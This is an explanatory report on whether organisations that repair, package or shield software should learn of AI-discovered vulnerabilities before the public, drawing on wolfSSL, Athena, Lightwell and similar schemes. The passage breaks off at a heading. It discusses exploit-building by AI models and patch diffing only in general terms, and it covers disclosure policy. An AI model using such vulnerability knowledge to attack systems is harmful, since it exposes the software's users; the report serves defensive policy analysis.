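# Should remediation partners be included in the response to AI-discovered software vulnerabilities?

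## How AI-discovered vulnerabilities are handled and who takes part

A vulnerability is a fault in software that lets someone break its security. Nearly all large programs contain some. Finding the serious ones used to take rare skill, so the people who had to act on the reports could more or less keep up. AI models removed this limit during 2026. Systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, have found thousands of flaws in operating systems, web browsers and the shared code they rely on. The slow part of the work is now checking the reports, repairing the code and installing the repairs.

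Both companies have given selected organisations early access to their models for defensive work. The first included large vendors, who fix their own products, and some maintainers, the people or groups responsible for an open-source project's code, often without pay. But a fix protects nobody until it reaches the machines that run the software, and other organisations do much of the work of getting it there. Some rewrite fixes for old versions or package them. Others run software for customers or filter the traffic that reaches it. People in the field disagree over whether these organisations should be told of a flaw before the public, since any of them could leak or exploit the information.

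### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A flaw in wolfSSL, fixed in April 2026, shows the usual steps and where a repair can stall. wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, which means that anyone may read and reuse its code. Other programs use it to make secure connections. It runs on billions of devices, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May. The library checks certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove they belong to the bank or email provider they claim to be. An authority signs a digest of each certificate, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A shorter digest makes a certificate easier to forge, so the standards set a minimum length. wolfSSL failed to check that length for one common type of signature, but only when certain other types were also switched on. Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* describes the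 flaw under its number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found the missing check and then built an exploit, a working method of attack. An attacker could use it to forge certificates and set up a fake bank website that would look legitimate to visitors.

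The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new and serious before anyone works on a fix. At Anthropic, staff or one of six independent security research firms reproduce the problem, reassess its severity and look for an existing fix. Then they write a detailed report for the maintainers. Triage is worthwhile because roughly one in ten of the findings that looked severe, and that Anthropic and these firms had assessed by May, turned out to be false. Some maintainers prefer to do the checking themselves and ask for the raw reports.

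A finder first shares a vulnerability by reporting it to the software's maintainer. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the wolfSSL vulnerability, and the project thanked him in its release notes, which a message in Openwall's mailing-list archive (2026) reproduces. Reporting privately first and publishing later by agreement is called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that has brokered such agreements since 1988, describes the practice as a loop in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Someone who knows of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. The guide acknowledges that the parties often answer these questions differently, and the dispute over remediation partners is almost entirely about whom to tell.

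A disclosure deadline and an embargo determine when a vulnerability and its fix become public. By software industry convention, which Anthropic follows, whoever finds a vulnerability publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch (a code change that removes the vulnerability) becomes available, if that is sooner. The embargo is an agreed period in which everyone who knows of the vulnerability keeps it secret and releases no fix. This leaves people exposed to a flaw that someone already knows how to remove, but it prevents an early fix from revealing the flaw to attackers. If one distributor shipped its corrected package a week before the others, attackers could compare it with the old one, work out what had changed, and attack the other distributors' customers.

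wolfSSL's developers merged their patch into the project's code on 6 April and released version 5.9.1 on 8 April, and the US government's vulnerability database listed the flaw on 9 April, by the dates that the security company Penligent gives. Because the project develops in the open, anyone watching its repository could probably have read the changed lines two days before users had a release to install. Anthropic kept back more than the code change revealed. It described the exploit only on 22 May, 44 days after the release, and even then in a few sentences, with the full technical analysis still to come.

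The upstream work, in the original project, was now complete. Many downstream users (those who package, embed or run the project's code) never install version 5.9.1, because they get wolfSSL from a distributor such as Debian, a volunteer project that assembles thousands of programs into a free operating system. For stability, Debian keeps each program in a given release at roughly the version it started with. Debian 12 carries wolfSSL 5.5.4 and Debian 13 carries 5.7.2. A patch written for the newest code may not fit either of them, so someone has to rewrite it for the old version (a backport), build the result into a package that users can install, and publish that package on Debian's servers.

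This can take a long time or never happen. Debian lists its wolfSSL 4.6.0 package, from an older Debian release, as vulnerable to the certificate flaw. wolfSSL 5.9.1 also fixed a memory error that an attacker can trigger remotely, and Debian's *CVE-2026-5264* shows the fix in Debian's development version while the packages for Debian 12 and 13 remain vulnerable. Backporting to those versions is possible, since Debian's *CVE-2026-6094* shows that another wolfSSL flaw has been fixed in both. The packages that carry this later fix are the same ones that Debian lists as still vulnerable to the memory error. An administrator could therefore install every wolfSSL update for Debian 12 and still run code with a publicly documented vulnerability.

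The last step is installing the fix. In April, heise online's *Security vulnerability* told administrators to install the new version, which may take a few minutes on a server. Cryptography libraries are also used in routers, sensors and other appliances, where the manufacturer has to build new firmware (the device's built-in software) and the owner has to load it. The CERT guide warns that repairing such devices may even require physically replacing them, and that nobody can expect it quickly, "if at all". People who can't install a fix can still use mitigation, which blocks or weakens an attack without removing the flaw, for example by filtering incoming traffic or switching off the affected feature.

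### Who counts as a remediation partner

Before the release, only Anthropic, wolfSSL's own developers and possibly a triage firm needed to know about the flaw. The dispute is over whether to include the organisations that worked on it afterwards, or could have worked on it beforehand. A remediation partner is an organisation that neither develops the AI model nor owns the flawed code, but can help to repair, adapt, distribute, deploy or shield that code. The definition covers four kinds of organisation, which do rather different work and need to know different things.

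Firms that triage reports and write patches work most directly with the findings. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet to help open-source projects fix the vulnerabilities that AI models find in them. Before a maintainer sees a finding, Trail of Bits engineers reproduce it, discard duplicates, correct the severity and draft a patch in the form the project prefers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. The bug-bounty company HackerOne and the research firm Calif also take part. People who do this work need the full details of each vulnerability, including the exploit, because they cannot otherwise tell whether the patch works.

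Distributors such as Debian backport patches and package the corrected software. They need the patch and enough understanding of the flaw to rewrite the patch for code that may be years older. With two weeks' notice, a distributor can have corrected packages ready on the day of release, but if it first learns of the flaw from the release notes, it starts work at the same time as attackers. The wolfSSL release notes were forwarded to a public list on 14 April, six days after the release, in a message archived by Openwall.

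Hosting, network and security providers can shield software they cannot repair. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), which describes a response plan proposed by OpenAI, a hosting company might use early notice to test a mitigation. A security vendor might write rules for a web application firewall, which blocks malicious traffic before it reaches a website. These providers don't need the patch, but they do need to know what an attack looks like, which is often the most dangerous information to leak. How much they can do also depends on the flaw. Firewall rules suit a fault in a web server or a web programming language. They would have helped much less with the wolfSSL flaw, because the failure happens inside the device that checks the certificate.

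Some service firms install fixes for customers who have no security staff of their own. TechInformed, reporting on an OpenAI policy plan of April 2026, lists hospitals, school districts, water utilities and municipalities as typical clients. OpenAI proposed to reach them through managed security providers and similar intermediaries. These firms arguably need the least information, and a package, a date and a warning to have people on shift would often be enough. They also have remote access to many customers' machines, so a breach at one firm can spread to its customers.

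An organisation's role in this scheme depends on the flaw. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, used an OpenAI model to find a hole that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular operating system. He reported it to Debian because Debian maintains the faulty code, which made Debian the code owner for that flaw and put Ubuntu's publisher downstream. For flaws in wolfSSL, Debian is the distributor. Calif found one of the flaws in the programming language PHP that OpenAI made public in October 2026, so it was a finder in that case, though it may have other roles elsewhere. Any rule about partners therefore has to be based on what an organisation can do about a particular flaw, since a permanent list of trusted names will fit some flaws badly.

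Coalitions complicate the classification further. Infosecurity Magazine lists five initiatives that organisations launched or announced between May and July 2026 to speed up repair: Project Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat), Athena (Chainguard), Akrites (the Linux Foundation), the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (a forum for financial firms) and the Open Secure AI Alliance (NVIDIA). A coalition that includes code owners, distributors and large users doesn't fit any of the four trades, and telling the coalition about a vulnerability can mean telling all three groups.

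This report does not count maintainers as partners, although some advocates do. Sonatype's *The AI race is becoming a remediation race*, from a company that sells tools for managing open-source components, argues for convening a whole "repair chain" of maintainers, foundations, commercial repair firms, distributors, package registries and cloud providers. It warns that without maintainers "fixes miss the architecture". That is a sound reason to involve maintainers, but their claim to early notice was never in doubt. They own the code and only they can accept a change into the original project, so a private report achieves very little unless it goes to them first. Counting them as partners would also bias the argument, because every good reason for telling wolfSSL's developers would then seem to support telling a hosting company.

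### Three things that inclusion can mean

"Including" an organisation in the response to AI-found flaws can mean letting it use the model, telling it about a finding, or giving it a fix before release. Most of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between these meanings.

Access to the model lets an organisation search for flaws itself. A bank with such access can scan its own systems, but doing so does not tell it what the AI company has found in wolfSSL. Access to a finding means that someone tells the organisation about a specific flaw in a program while the flaw is still secret. The recipient can be a Debian volunteer and does not need AI to make good use of the information. Access to the fix before release means receiving the corrected software, or a protection built from knowledge of the flaw, before other users do. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes a business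 in which companies pool AI findings privately, prepare fixes under embargo and deliver repaired packages to "paying subscribers or vetted coalition members" before disclosure.

Giving someone a fix reveals almost as much as giving them the finding. The companies in Saini's account justify their secrecy by pointing out that people can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours, and a subscriber could do the same with a patch received in confidence. A protection that the provider runs on its own equipment is safer in this respect. For example, a firewall company's filter can protect a website against an attack without the website's owner learning that the attack exists.

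Giving someone access to a model also carries different risks from giving them a finding. A dishonest user of a model can look for new flaws in any software, but the AI company can monitor that use and stop it. Under its April plan, OpenAI can reduce users' quotas, move them to a lower tier or remove them if it detects abuse. A dishonest or careless recipient of a finding can harm only the users of one program, but nobody can take the knowledge back. Identity checks and usage monitoring therefore suit model accounts, but they are weak evidence that a firm can keep a finding secret for three weeks.

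Some well-known statements concern access to AI models and tools rather than early notice of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. This is not a proposal to share embargoed information with that many people. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked whether AI companies should set the terms of these partnerships and decide whom to invite. She was asking about access to a model. The question applies at least as strongly to the other two kinds of inclusion, though the answers may differ.

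### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their members

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026, the day before the wolfSSL release, because it judged the model too good at breaking software for general sale. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve organisations: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software could also use the model on their own code and on open-source code. Some of the named companies are remediation partners by trade, as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection and Amazon hosts other people's software, but they joined as users of the model.

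On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose them by how much harm a successful attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The new members included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few members in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that the company declined to name the new members, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Because the test is based on the importance of an organisation's own code, a small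 firm that backports other people's fixes could fail it even if its work would do a great deal of good.

Security vendors got a clearer role in August, when Anthropic began to offer the abilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, through partners' products. It also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October the company folded Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the terms:

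- Defense Access is for investigating incidents and analysing flaws. In-house security teams can apply, and so can companies that run critical infrastructure, small security firms, maintainers of open-source projects and lone researchers who have reported flaws before. Anthropic aims to answer within days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks and is open only to organisations.
- Specialized Access, with the fewest blocks, is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls.

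Glasswing's members moved into the Specialized tier. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation in that tier. Since October, then, a triage firm or a maintainer has been able to apply for Anthropic's strongest cyber models without an invitation. The tiers govern what a member may do with a model, and membership doesn't guarantee early notice of flaws in anyone else's software.

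OpenAI offered wider access from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) set up a pilot in which access to stronger capabilities depends on a user's identity and on signals of trust, with a separate invitation-only programme for teams that want a more permissive model. In April the company extended the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Its policy plan argued against confining such models to a few chosen organisations, which was roughly what Anthropic was doing at the time. The drawback of wider access is thin vetting at the lowest level. Justicz told Fernholz that a photograph of a driver's licence had been enough to get in.

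According to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May. It brought OpenAI's security models, tools and partnerships under one name. OpenAI later added two tiers: Blue for common defensive work, and Red for approved organisations that need specialised models. A partner programme opened in June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) lists 28 firms, including Akamai, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM, Accenture and Wiz, that may build the models into what they sell. Customers benefit from the models through these offerings, but direct access stays with the partners. Most of the 28 would count as remediation partners of the kind that shields systems or installs fixes, and OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* explicitly allows partner-run services.

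OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by 3 September Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and partners had announced more than 35 products and services. In the same announcement, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, with priority for water and electricity operators, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* listed public bodies that had joined: NATO's communications agency, ENISA, the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, and a Ukrainian ministry.

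Patch the Planet works differently, because it passes on findings and draft fixes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists cURL, Python, the Go project and Sigstore among the first participants, all projects that much other software depends on. Maintainers can apply to join, and each engagement starts with a consultation about what the project wants. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the vulnerabilities. By the start of November, 65 open-source projects were under review, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The scheme originally included code owners and the firms helping them, but nobody further downstream.

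That changed with PHP, where OpenAI's later announcement, *Patch the Planet*, dated 21 October, says that the maintainers led the fixes while Wiz, Cloudflare and others, which did not own the code, helped to prepare protections before the flaw was disclosed. OpenAI now proposes to make such a head start a regular stage of its response to critical flaws, with the maintainers making the final decision on who gets it.

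When an AI model has found a serious flaw in widely used software and the maintainer knows about it, should any organisation that neither develops the model nor owns the code receive the finding, or the fix, before the public does? If so, which of the four trades should receive early notice, how much should each learn, and how far in advance? Otherwise, they all find out on the day of release, at the same time as attackers. Early notice is justified when the benefit of protecting users sooner outweighs the added risk that the flaw leaks before any user has a fix.

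## The case for including organisations that can apply fixes

The case for early notice starts from what an organisation can do about a flaw. It has four premises:

1. Knowing about a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, or blocks attacks on it, where the software runs.
2. Finders and code owners cannot repair every version in use.
3. Other organisations can repair or shield those versions.
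4. They need to know before the public does, or their protection will arrive too late.

If all of this is true, excluding organisations that can apply fixes leaves people exposed for longer than necessary. Hardly anyone disputes that knowing about a vulnerability does not by itself protect anyone. The other premises need evidence, especially the claim about timing.

### Why finders and maintainers cannot repair everything

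One reason to include these organisations is the number of flaws that AI finds. Chainguard, an American company that sells rebuilt and patched versions of open-source software, confirmed more than a dozen flaws in a single project during a six-hour run of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of them let an attacker run code without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), which reprints a September status report by Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. A volunteer who receives a dozen such reports in one afternoon may need weeks to deal with them.

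Some maintainers never respond. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, an update from July, describes many as unreachable, burned out, or no longer connected with their projects. It says that about 6% of the findings from one large programme, which it does not name, get fixed in the original project. Chainguard estimates that even well-run coordinated disclosure might reach half of all projects at best. The company has a reason to describe the situation this way, since it sells an alternative to relying on maintainers, but the Debian packages still waiting for a wolfSSL fix suggest that the problem is real.

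Extra maintainers would not necessarily solve the separate problem of fixing old versions. Lorenc writes that projects typically refuse to merge fixes into old versions, and thinks they are right. The developers rewrote the code years ago, they no longer keep a branch for the old version, and the correct advice is to upgrade. Many companies cannot upgrade quickly. IBM and Red Hat blame breaking changes, where a new version no longer works with programs written for the old one, and the long rounds of testing that follow. AI scanning makes this problem worse, because companies scan the software they actually run. A large share of the flaws that reach Chainguard affect only old versions.

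Brian Fox, the chief technology officer of Sonatype, argues that government policy has to bring together more than model providers and security vendors. A bank, an agency or a cloud company may now be able to find more flaws in a project than the project's own developers can, so knowledge of the flaws builds up in organisations that aren't responsible for the code. Fox particularly stresses the role of distributors, package managers and registries (the public servers from which developers download components), because most users receive fixes only through them. If policy leaves out the firms that write patches, large companies have nobody to call in an emergency.

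Fox is asking for seats in a policy process, which is a smaller request than early notice of a particular flaw. The request also comes with the condition that, if the current version of a program contains the flaw, the definitive fix should go into the original project, even if some customers need a temporary patch first. Otherwise, fixes accumulate in private collections and the shared code that everyone builds on gets weaker.

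The leading advocates all stand to earn money if the argument succeeds. Sonatype sells tools and also runs Maven Central, the main public registry for Java, so it is among the organisations that Fox wants included. Chainguard sells the repaired builds that it wants to prepare in advance. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat charge for backports. CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software monitors customers' machines, sells assessments and shares the repair work with consulting firms. Network companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which have joined Chainguard's coalition, sell shielding. Their financial interest doesn't make the premises false, and a company that couldn't sustain a business in repair probably wouldn't be very good at it. But nearly all the numbers below come from these companies, and outsiders can check very few of those numbers.

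### Athena: private builds and a feed for security firms

Chainguard launched the Athena coalition on 15 June 2026 with ten other founding members, including Cisco, Cloudflare, the consultancy PwC, and the banks BNY and JPMorganChase. Earlier that month, Chainguard had committed $50 million and 100 engineers to defending open-source software against AI-driven attacks, according to Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026).

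Members submit findings to Athena through an encrypted portal. Many find flaws with models they can use through Glasswing or Daybreak. The submitter decides what to share, with whom, and how long the embargo should last, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Chainguard removes duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and checks whether the newest version still contains it.

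Chainguard then writes a fix and rebuilds the whole library as a private, "hardened" version. It fixes many findings in one library together, so that a stronger model scanning the same code later should find fewer flaws. Chainguard's *Athena*, the coalition's own page, states that members can install the build 30 days before disclosure. Throughout the embargo, the company checks activity in the original project for signs that someone else has found the same flaw. Such builds can reach users before the original project releases its own fix, as Chainguard's PHP fixes did in October 2026.

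Firms that run networks or sell security products get a separate feed of flaws, with more detail than ordinary members receive. They use it to write traffic rules, detection signatures and other mitigations. To join, a firm submits what Chainguard calls a capability manifest, which describes the software the firm cares about, the kinds of flaw it can block and the lead time it needs, with worked examples. Someone at Chainguard reviews each manifest before the firm receives any secret details. Software then compares every new flaw with the manifests and selects which firms to tell, and when. Firms accept or decline each flaw they are matched with, and Chainguard uses their answers to improve later matching.

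The manifests, unlike a fixed list of trusted companies, tie early notice to what a firm can do about a particular flaw. According to the July update, 86% of the flaws submitted by then were reachable over a network. Network filters could cover roughly that share at most, since they also have to tell an attack from ordinary traffic. In July, however, Chainguard was still collecting manifests and building the routing, so its account of an example flaw, in which anyone who tries the exploit "hits a wall", describes how the system is meant to work.

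In the last stage, Athena hands the fix to Akrites, the Linux Foundation's response team for open-source flaws, which contacts the maintainers and discloses the flaw. When only old versions contain the flaw, Chainguard handles disclosure itself and gives everyone the patch files on the day of disclosure. All customers of Chainguard Libraries, the company's package service, also receive the members' patches on disclosure day.

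Chainguard (2026) reported at the launch that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced over 2,000 patches across 500 projects. By 7 July, findings had passed 40,000, and the company rated 42% of them critical or high. Lorenc's September report still gave the number of patches as "more than 2,000". Some of the gap is no cause for concern, since one patch can cover several findings and a duplicate needs none. But the gap seems at odds with Lorenc's statement in the same report that generating fixes was never the bottleneck. Small inconsistencies elsewhere also call for caution, such as the July update giving the share of flaws in packages more than five years old as both 7% and 11%.

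In late November the Athena page listed a new total of 21,175 "validated zero days". A zero-day is normally a flaw with no fix yet, but Chainguard must be using the term loosely if it includes the many flaws that newer versions have already removed. If the validated flaws come from the same pool as the July findings, about half of the 40,000 have been validated so far. The page does not list how many fixes the original projects have accepted. That number would show how far Athena's repairs reach people outside the coalition, and whether Athena meets Fox's condition.

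At the launch, Chainguard expected the first wave of disclosures in July, but it began on 28 September, with about fifty flaws that Lorenc describes as deliberately low-stakes. The more dangerous flaws go through Akrites under embargo. All of the first fifty were silent fixes, meaning that the project had already removed the flaw from its newest version, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had requested a CVE number for it. Security scanners look flaws up by CVE number, so a company running an old version gets no warning. Where a project had no way of accepting fixes to old versions, Chainguard planned to publish a patch for each flaw and an advisory listing every affected version in a format scanners can read.

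### Lightwell: a backport to order

Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat announced in May 2026, backports patches for the libraries that companies build into their applications. Red Hat has provided this service to customers of its own operating system for over two decades. IBM and Red Hat put the investment in Lightwell at $5 billion and the workforce at more than 20,000 engineers.

The scheme has two parts. Lightwell Network is a catalogue of repaired packages, more than 6,500 of them at the commercial launch in July, that subscribers can install in place of the public ones. Lightwell Clearinghouse takes requests. Infosecurity Magazine describes how Red Hat handles one:

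1. A customer reports a flaw in a specific version of a package.
2. Red Hat checks that the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it affects that version.
3. Red Hat writes a patch or backport for exactly that version.
4. It coordinates with the original project so that the fix is technically acceptable there.
5. It builds the corrected package on its own machines.
6. It signs the package and attests how it built it, which lets the customer verify that nobody has tampered with it.
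7. The customer installs the finished package.

AI tools help write the patches, and people test and validate them before customers receive them, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*. A finder or a volunteer maintainer would rarely do this work for a single company's four-year-old version. IBM's first priority is Java, where regulated industries most need fixes to specific versions, and IBM promises Python, JavaScript and Go packages later on its *Lightwell* page.

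Red Hat coordinates with the original project after developing its patch, so the maintainers may learn of the flaw later than a commercial firm does. Many maintainers would welcome getting a tested fix along with the report. But by then the customer's security staff and a team at Red Hat already know about the flaw, and the maintainers had no say in whether to tell them.

In October, IBM and Red Hat opened the Clearinghouse beyond the financial industry and announced that Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in popular Java libraries. FOSS Force's *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the draft press release gave the number as 300 on Friday, and that it had risen to 400 by Monday morning. FOSS Force takes the increase as proof of how fast AI finds flaws, but the companies might also have changed what they counted,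 and outsiders cannot tell. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the companies named no libraries and gave no CVE numbers, severity ratings or time frame.

Red Hat promises to send applicable fixes back to the original projects while keeping the embargo for Clearinghouse customers. Anyone outside the programme who uses the same libraries has to wait for the public release. Critics object that this protects paying members first. Advocates answer that nobody would have written the backport without the customer's money.

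### QuiltWorks: consultants inside the company

CrowdStrike's Project QuiltWorks, launched in April 2026, sends people to help companies fix vulnerabilities in their software. Its first partners were OpenAI and the service firms Accenture, EY, Kroll and IBM's security consultancy. An engagement starts with a review of the client's defences and of how much repair work its staff can handle. Next, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic scan the client's applications. Specialists who simulate attacks then rank the findings by how easily a real attacker could use them and how much damage would follow. Finally, consultants guide the repair, working on the code inside the company. CrowdStrike says the partner network has more than 10,000 certified professionals.

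In May CrowdStrike reported that an EY client, one of the hundred largest American companies, had found nearly 45 million vulnerabilities within hours. That number presumably counts the same flaw each time it appears, but if every professional in the network worked for this one client, each would still have about 4,500 entries to deal with. CrowdStrike concedes that "not everything can be patched", so ranking vulnerabilities is at least as important as repairing them. The announcement's other early result was that Accenture had built 27 AI agents for tasks such as assessment, reporting and mitigation. Neither result shows how many flaws were repaired, and the announcement also lists new business for the partners among the achievements.

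QuiltWorks has grown quickly. Amazon Web Services joined in June, by which time the scheme also included cyber insurance, and in August CrowdStrike opened it to service providers for small and medium-sized businesses (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike Expands QuiltWorks Frontier AI Initiative To SMB-Focused Partners*). In September the company added Falcon IQ, more than 50 AI agents that automate parts of the assessment, ranking and repair (SC Media, *CrowdStrike launches AI agents for Project QuiltWorks*).

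QuiltWorks is good evidence that outside firms can add repair capacity, but it has little bearing on early notice, because much of the code belongs to the client, who may show it to anyone. A consultant who finds a mistake in a bank's own payment program can fix it that week without asking another organisation to keep the flaw secret. Confidentiality becomes a problem when the flaw is in a library that thousands of other companies also use.

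### A bank finds a flaw in someone else's library

Athena began when BNY and JPMorganChase told Chainguard that AI models were finding flaws for them in open-source packages that the banks were not equipped to fix, as Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, recalled to Infosecurity Magazine.

Suppose a bank scans its software and finds that a library for reading PDF files will run commands hidden in a malicious document. The bank uses version 2.4, which is five years old. The project now develops version 5, which has the same flaw. The bank reports the flaw to the maintainers, who publish a fix for version 5 after 40 days.

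Without a partner, the bank has to move its application to version 5, where functions have new names and behave differently. The move starts on the day of the discovery and takes 60 days. For the last 20 days, attackers can read the published fix and work out the flaw while the bank is still running version 2.4. The bank's own programmers could try to backport the fix, but they have never worked on this library, and a bad patch might stop documents from loading or leave part of the flaw unfixed.

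With a partner, the bank sends the same report to the maintainers and to Red Hat. Red Hat takes five days to backport a fix to version 2.4. Because nothing else in the package has changed, the bank needs only ten days to test and install the update. The bank is protected from the flaw on day 15, almost four weeks before the public learns of it.

The bank had an advantage in both cases because it found the vulnerability. An insurer that also runs version 2.4 but has never scanned it is the better test of early notice. Suppose the insurer also needs 60 days for an upgrade and ten days for a backported package.

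| How the insurer gets a fix | Day it is safe | Days exposed after publication |
|---|---|---|
| It upgrades to version 5 without a partner | 100 | 60 |
| A partner learns of the flaw on release day and backports the fix | 55 | 15 |
| A partner learns early and delivers the package on release day | 50 | 10 |
| A partner learns early and delivers the package before release | 15 at the earliest | 0 |

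Having a remediation partner saves the insurer 45 days, even without sharing any information in confidence. Telling the partner early saves another five days. The remaining ten can be eliminated only if the insurer receives the fix before the public does, in which case one more company could work out the flaw.

The existing schemes give customers different access to fixes. An Athena member receives its build before disclosure, while a Chainguard Libraries customer outside the coalition gets the patch on the day of disclosure. A company that uses an affected Java library but hasn't joined Lightwell may have to upgrade like everyone else.

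### Do partners need the details before release?

The numbers in the example are assumptions, and the value of early notice depends heavily on how long a backport takes. Telling the partner early saves the insurer three weeks of exposure if the backport takes three weeks, but only a day if an AI model can write and test it overnight. Lorenc's remark that fixes were never the bottleneck therefore weakens the case for early notice, at least for firms that rewrite patches.

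A single day can still matter a great deal, because attackers need only hours to build an exploit from a published patch. A remediation partner that starts work on release day will nearly always finish after the first attackers do. Giving the partner a finished patch that morning would solve the problem only if someone had already adapted it to the version the partner's customers run. The original projects usually won't do this, so whoever does needs to see the vulnerability details in advance.

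A finished patch on release day is of little use to shielding firms, which need to know what an attack looks like. Someone who understands the exploit must write the filter rule and test it against ordinary traffic so that it doesn't block legitimate visitors. Once the rule works, the provider can switch it on across its own equipment without waiting for customers to act. Blake Darché of Cloudflare says in Chainguard's launch announcement that Cloudflare already deploys automated protections of this kind before flaws become public. Such firms may need the details only days or even hours before release. Chainguard uses its manifests to ask each firm how much lead time it needs, and publishing the answers would help settle how early to share the details.

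The case for early notice is weakest for the silent fixes among Athena's first disclosures. The repaired code had been public for months or years, and any attacker with a capable model could have compared it with the old version. Users of the old version lacked a patch that fitted it and a warning that they needed one. Chainguard could supply both without telling anyone in advance. Its 30-day head start still helps members, because the advisory draws attackers to a change they may have overlooked. But the delay leaves everyone else on the old version without a warning for another month.

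Chainguard's strongest reason for acting before release is that attackers may exploit a flaw before then. Lorenc claimed at the launch that exploits now arrive before flaws are disclosed. Where that happens, a package on release day comes too late for some victims, and only an early build or a filter could have protected them. The strength of this argument depends on how often attackers find the same flaw during the embargo. Chainguard says it watches for independent discovery, but its announcements don't include the number of Athena's flaws that attackers had already exploited.

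Another argument for telling several organisations at once is that it could reduce duplicated work. Chainguard's *Everything we announced during AI Readiness Innovation Week* warns that a model could find a flaw and someone could report it to one vendor, while the rest of the industry, including the maintainers, knows nothing about it. Each cloud company and security team would then keep its own privately patched copy, with no common record of what has been fixed. Athena's hardened builds are also private copies, though members share them and Chainguard intends the fixes to reach the original projects.

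Avoiding duplicate work can also be a reason to tell fewer organisations. Once one capable firm has written and tested a backport for version 2.4, a second firm can deliver it without knowing the details of the flaw, and can receive the package shortly before the release or on the day. Filters are harder to share, because a rule that works on Cloudflare's network may need rewriting for Akamai's. Being able to repair a particular old version is therefore a good reason to give the first such firm early details, but a much weaker reason to give them to a fifth.

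## The case for telling as few organisations as possible

The case for telling few organisations is that each additional recipient can protect its own customers a little sooner, but a leak harms everyone who uses the software. In the example of the PDF library, telling a partner early saves the insurer between five and fifteen days of exposure. If someone at the partner accidentally reveals the details on day 20, and the maintainers plan to publish their fix on day 40, attackers have up to twenty days to attack users of the library, most of whom have never heard of the partner. The maintainers can release the fix early, but then they have less time to test it, and people on old versions still have to wait for a backport.

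A leak also can't be undone, and an honest recipient can cause one. An engineer who copies a patch into a public code repository by mistake can do as much damage as someone who steals it. This is the reason for the need-to-know rule, under which a person receives the information only if they cannot do their part of the repair without it.

Even a hint can help an attacker. In 2022 the developers of OpenSSL, a cryptography library that much of the world's server software relies on, announced a security release some days ahead. They withheld the details, but people knew that the flaw affected versions 3.0 and later. The security company Sophos advised users to list every copy of OpenSSL they ran, eSecurity Planet reported, and the project's Mark Cox agreed. An attacker could use the same notice to narrow a search, because a flaw that affects only 3.0 and later is probably in code added or changed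 for 3.0. A high severity rating also makes the flaw worth days of searching. Few people could have found it within days in 2022, but now that Chainguard has found a dozen flaws in one project in six hours, a few days looks like plenty of time. A notice that was sensible four years ago may therefore reveal too much today.

### What the CERT guide advises

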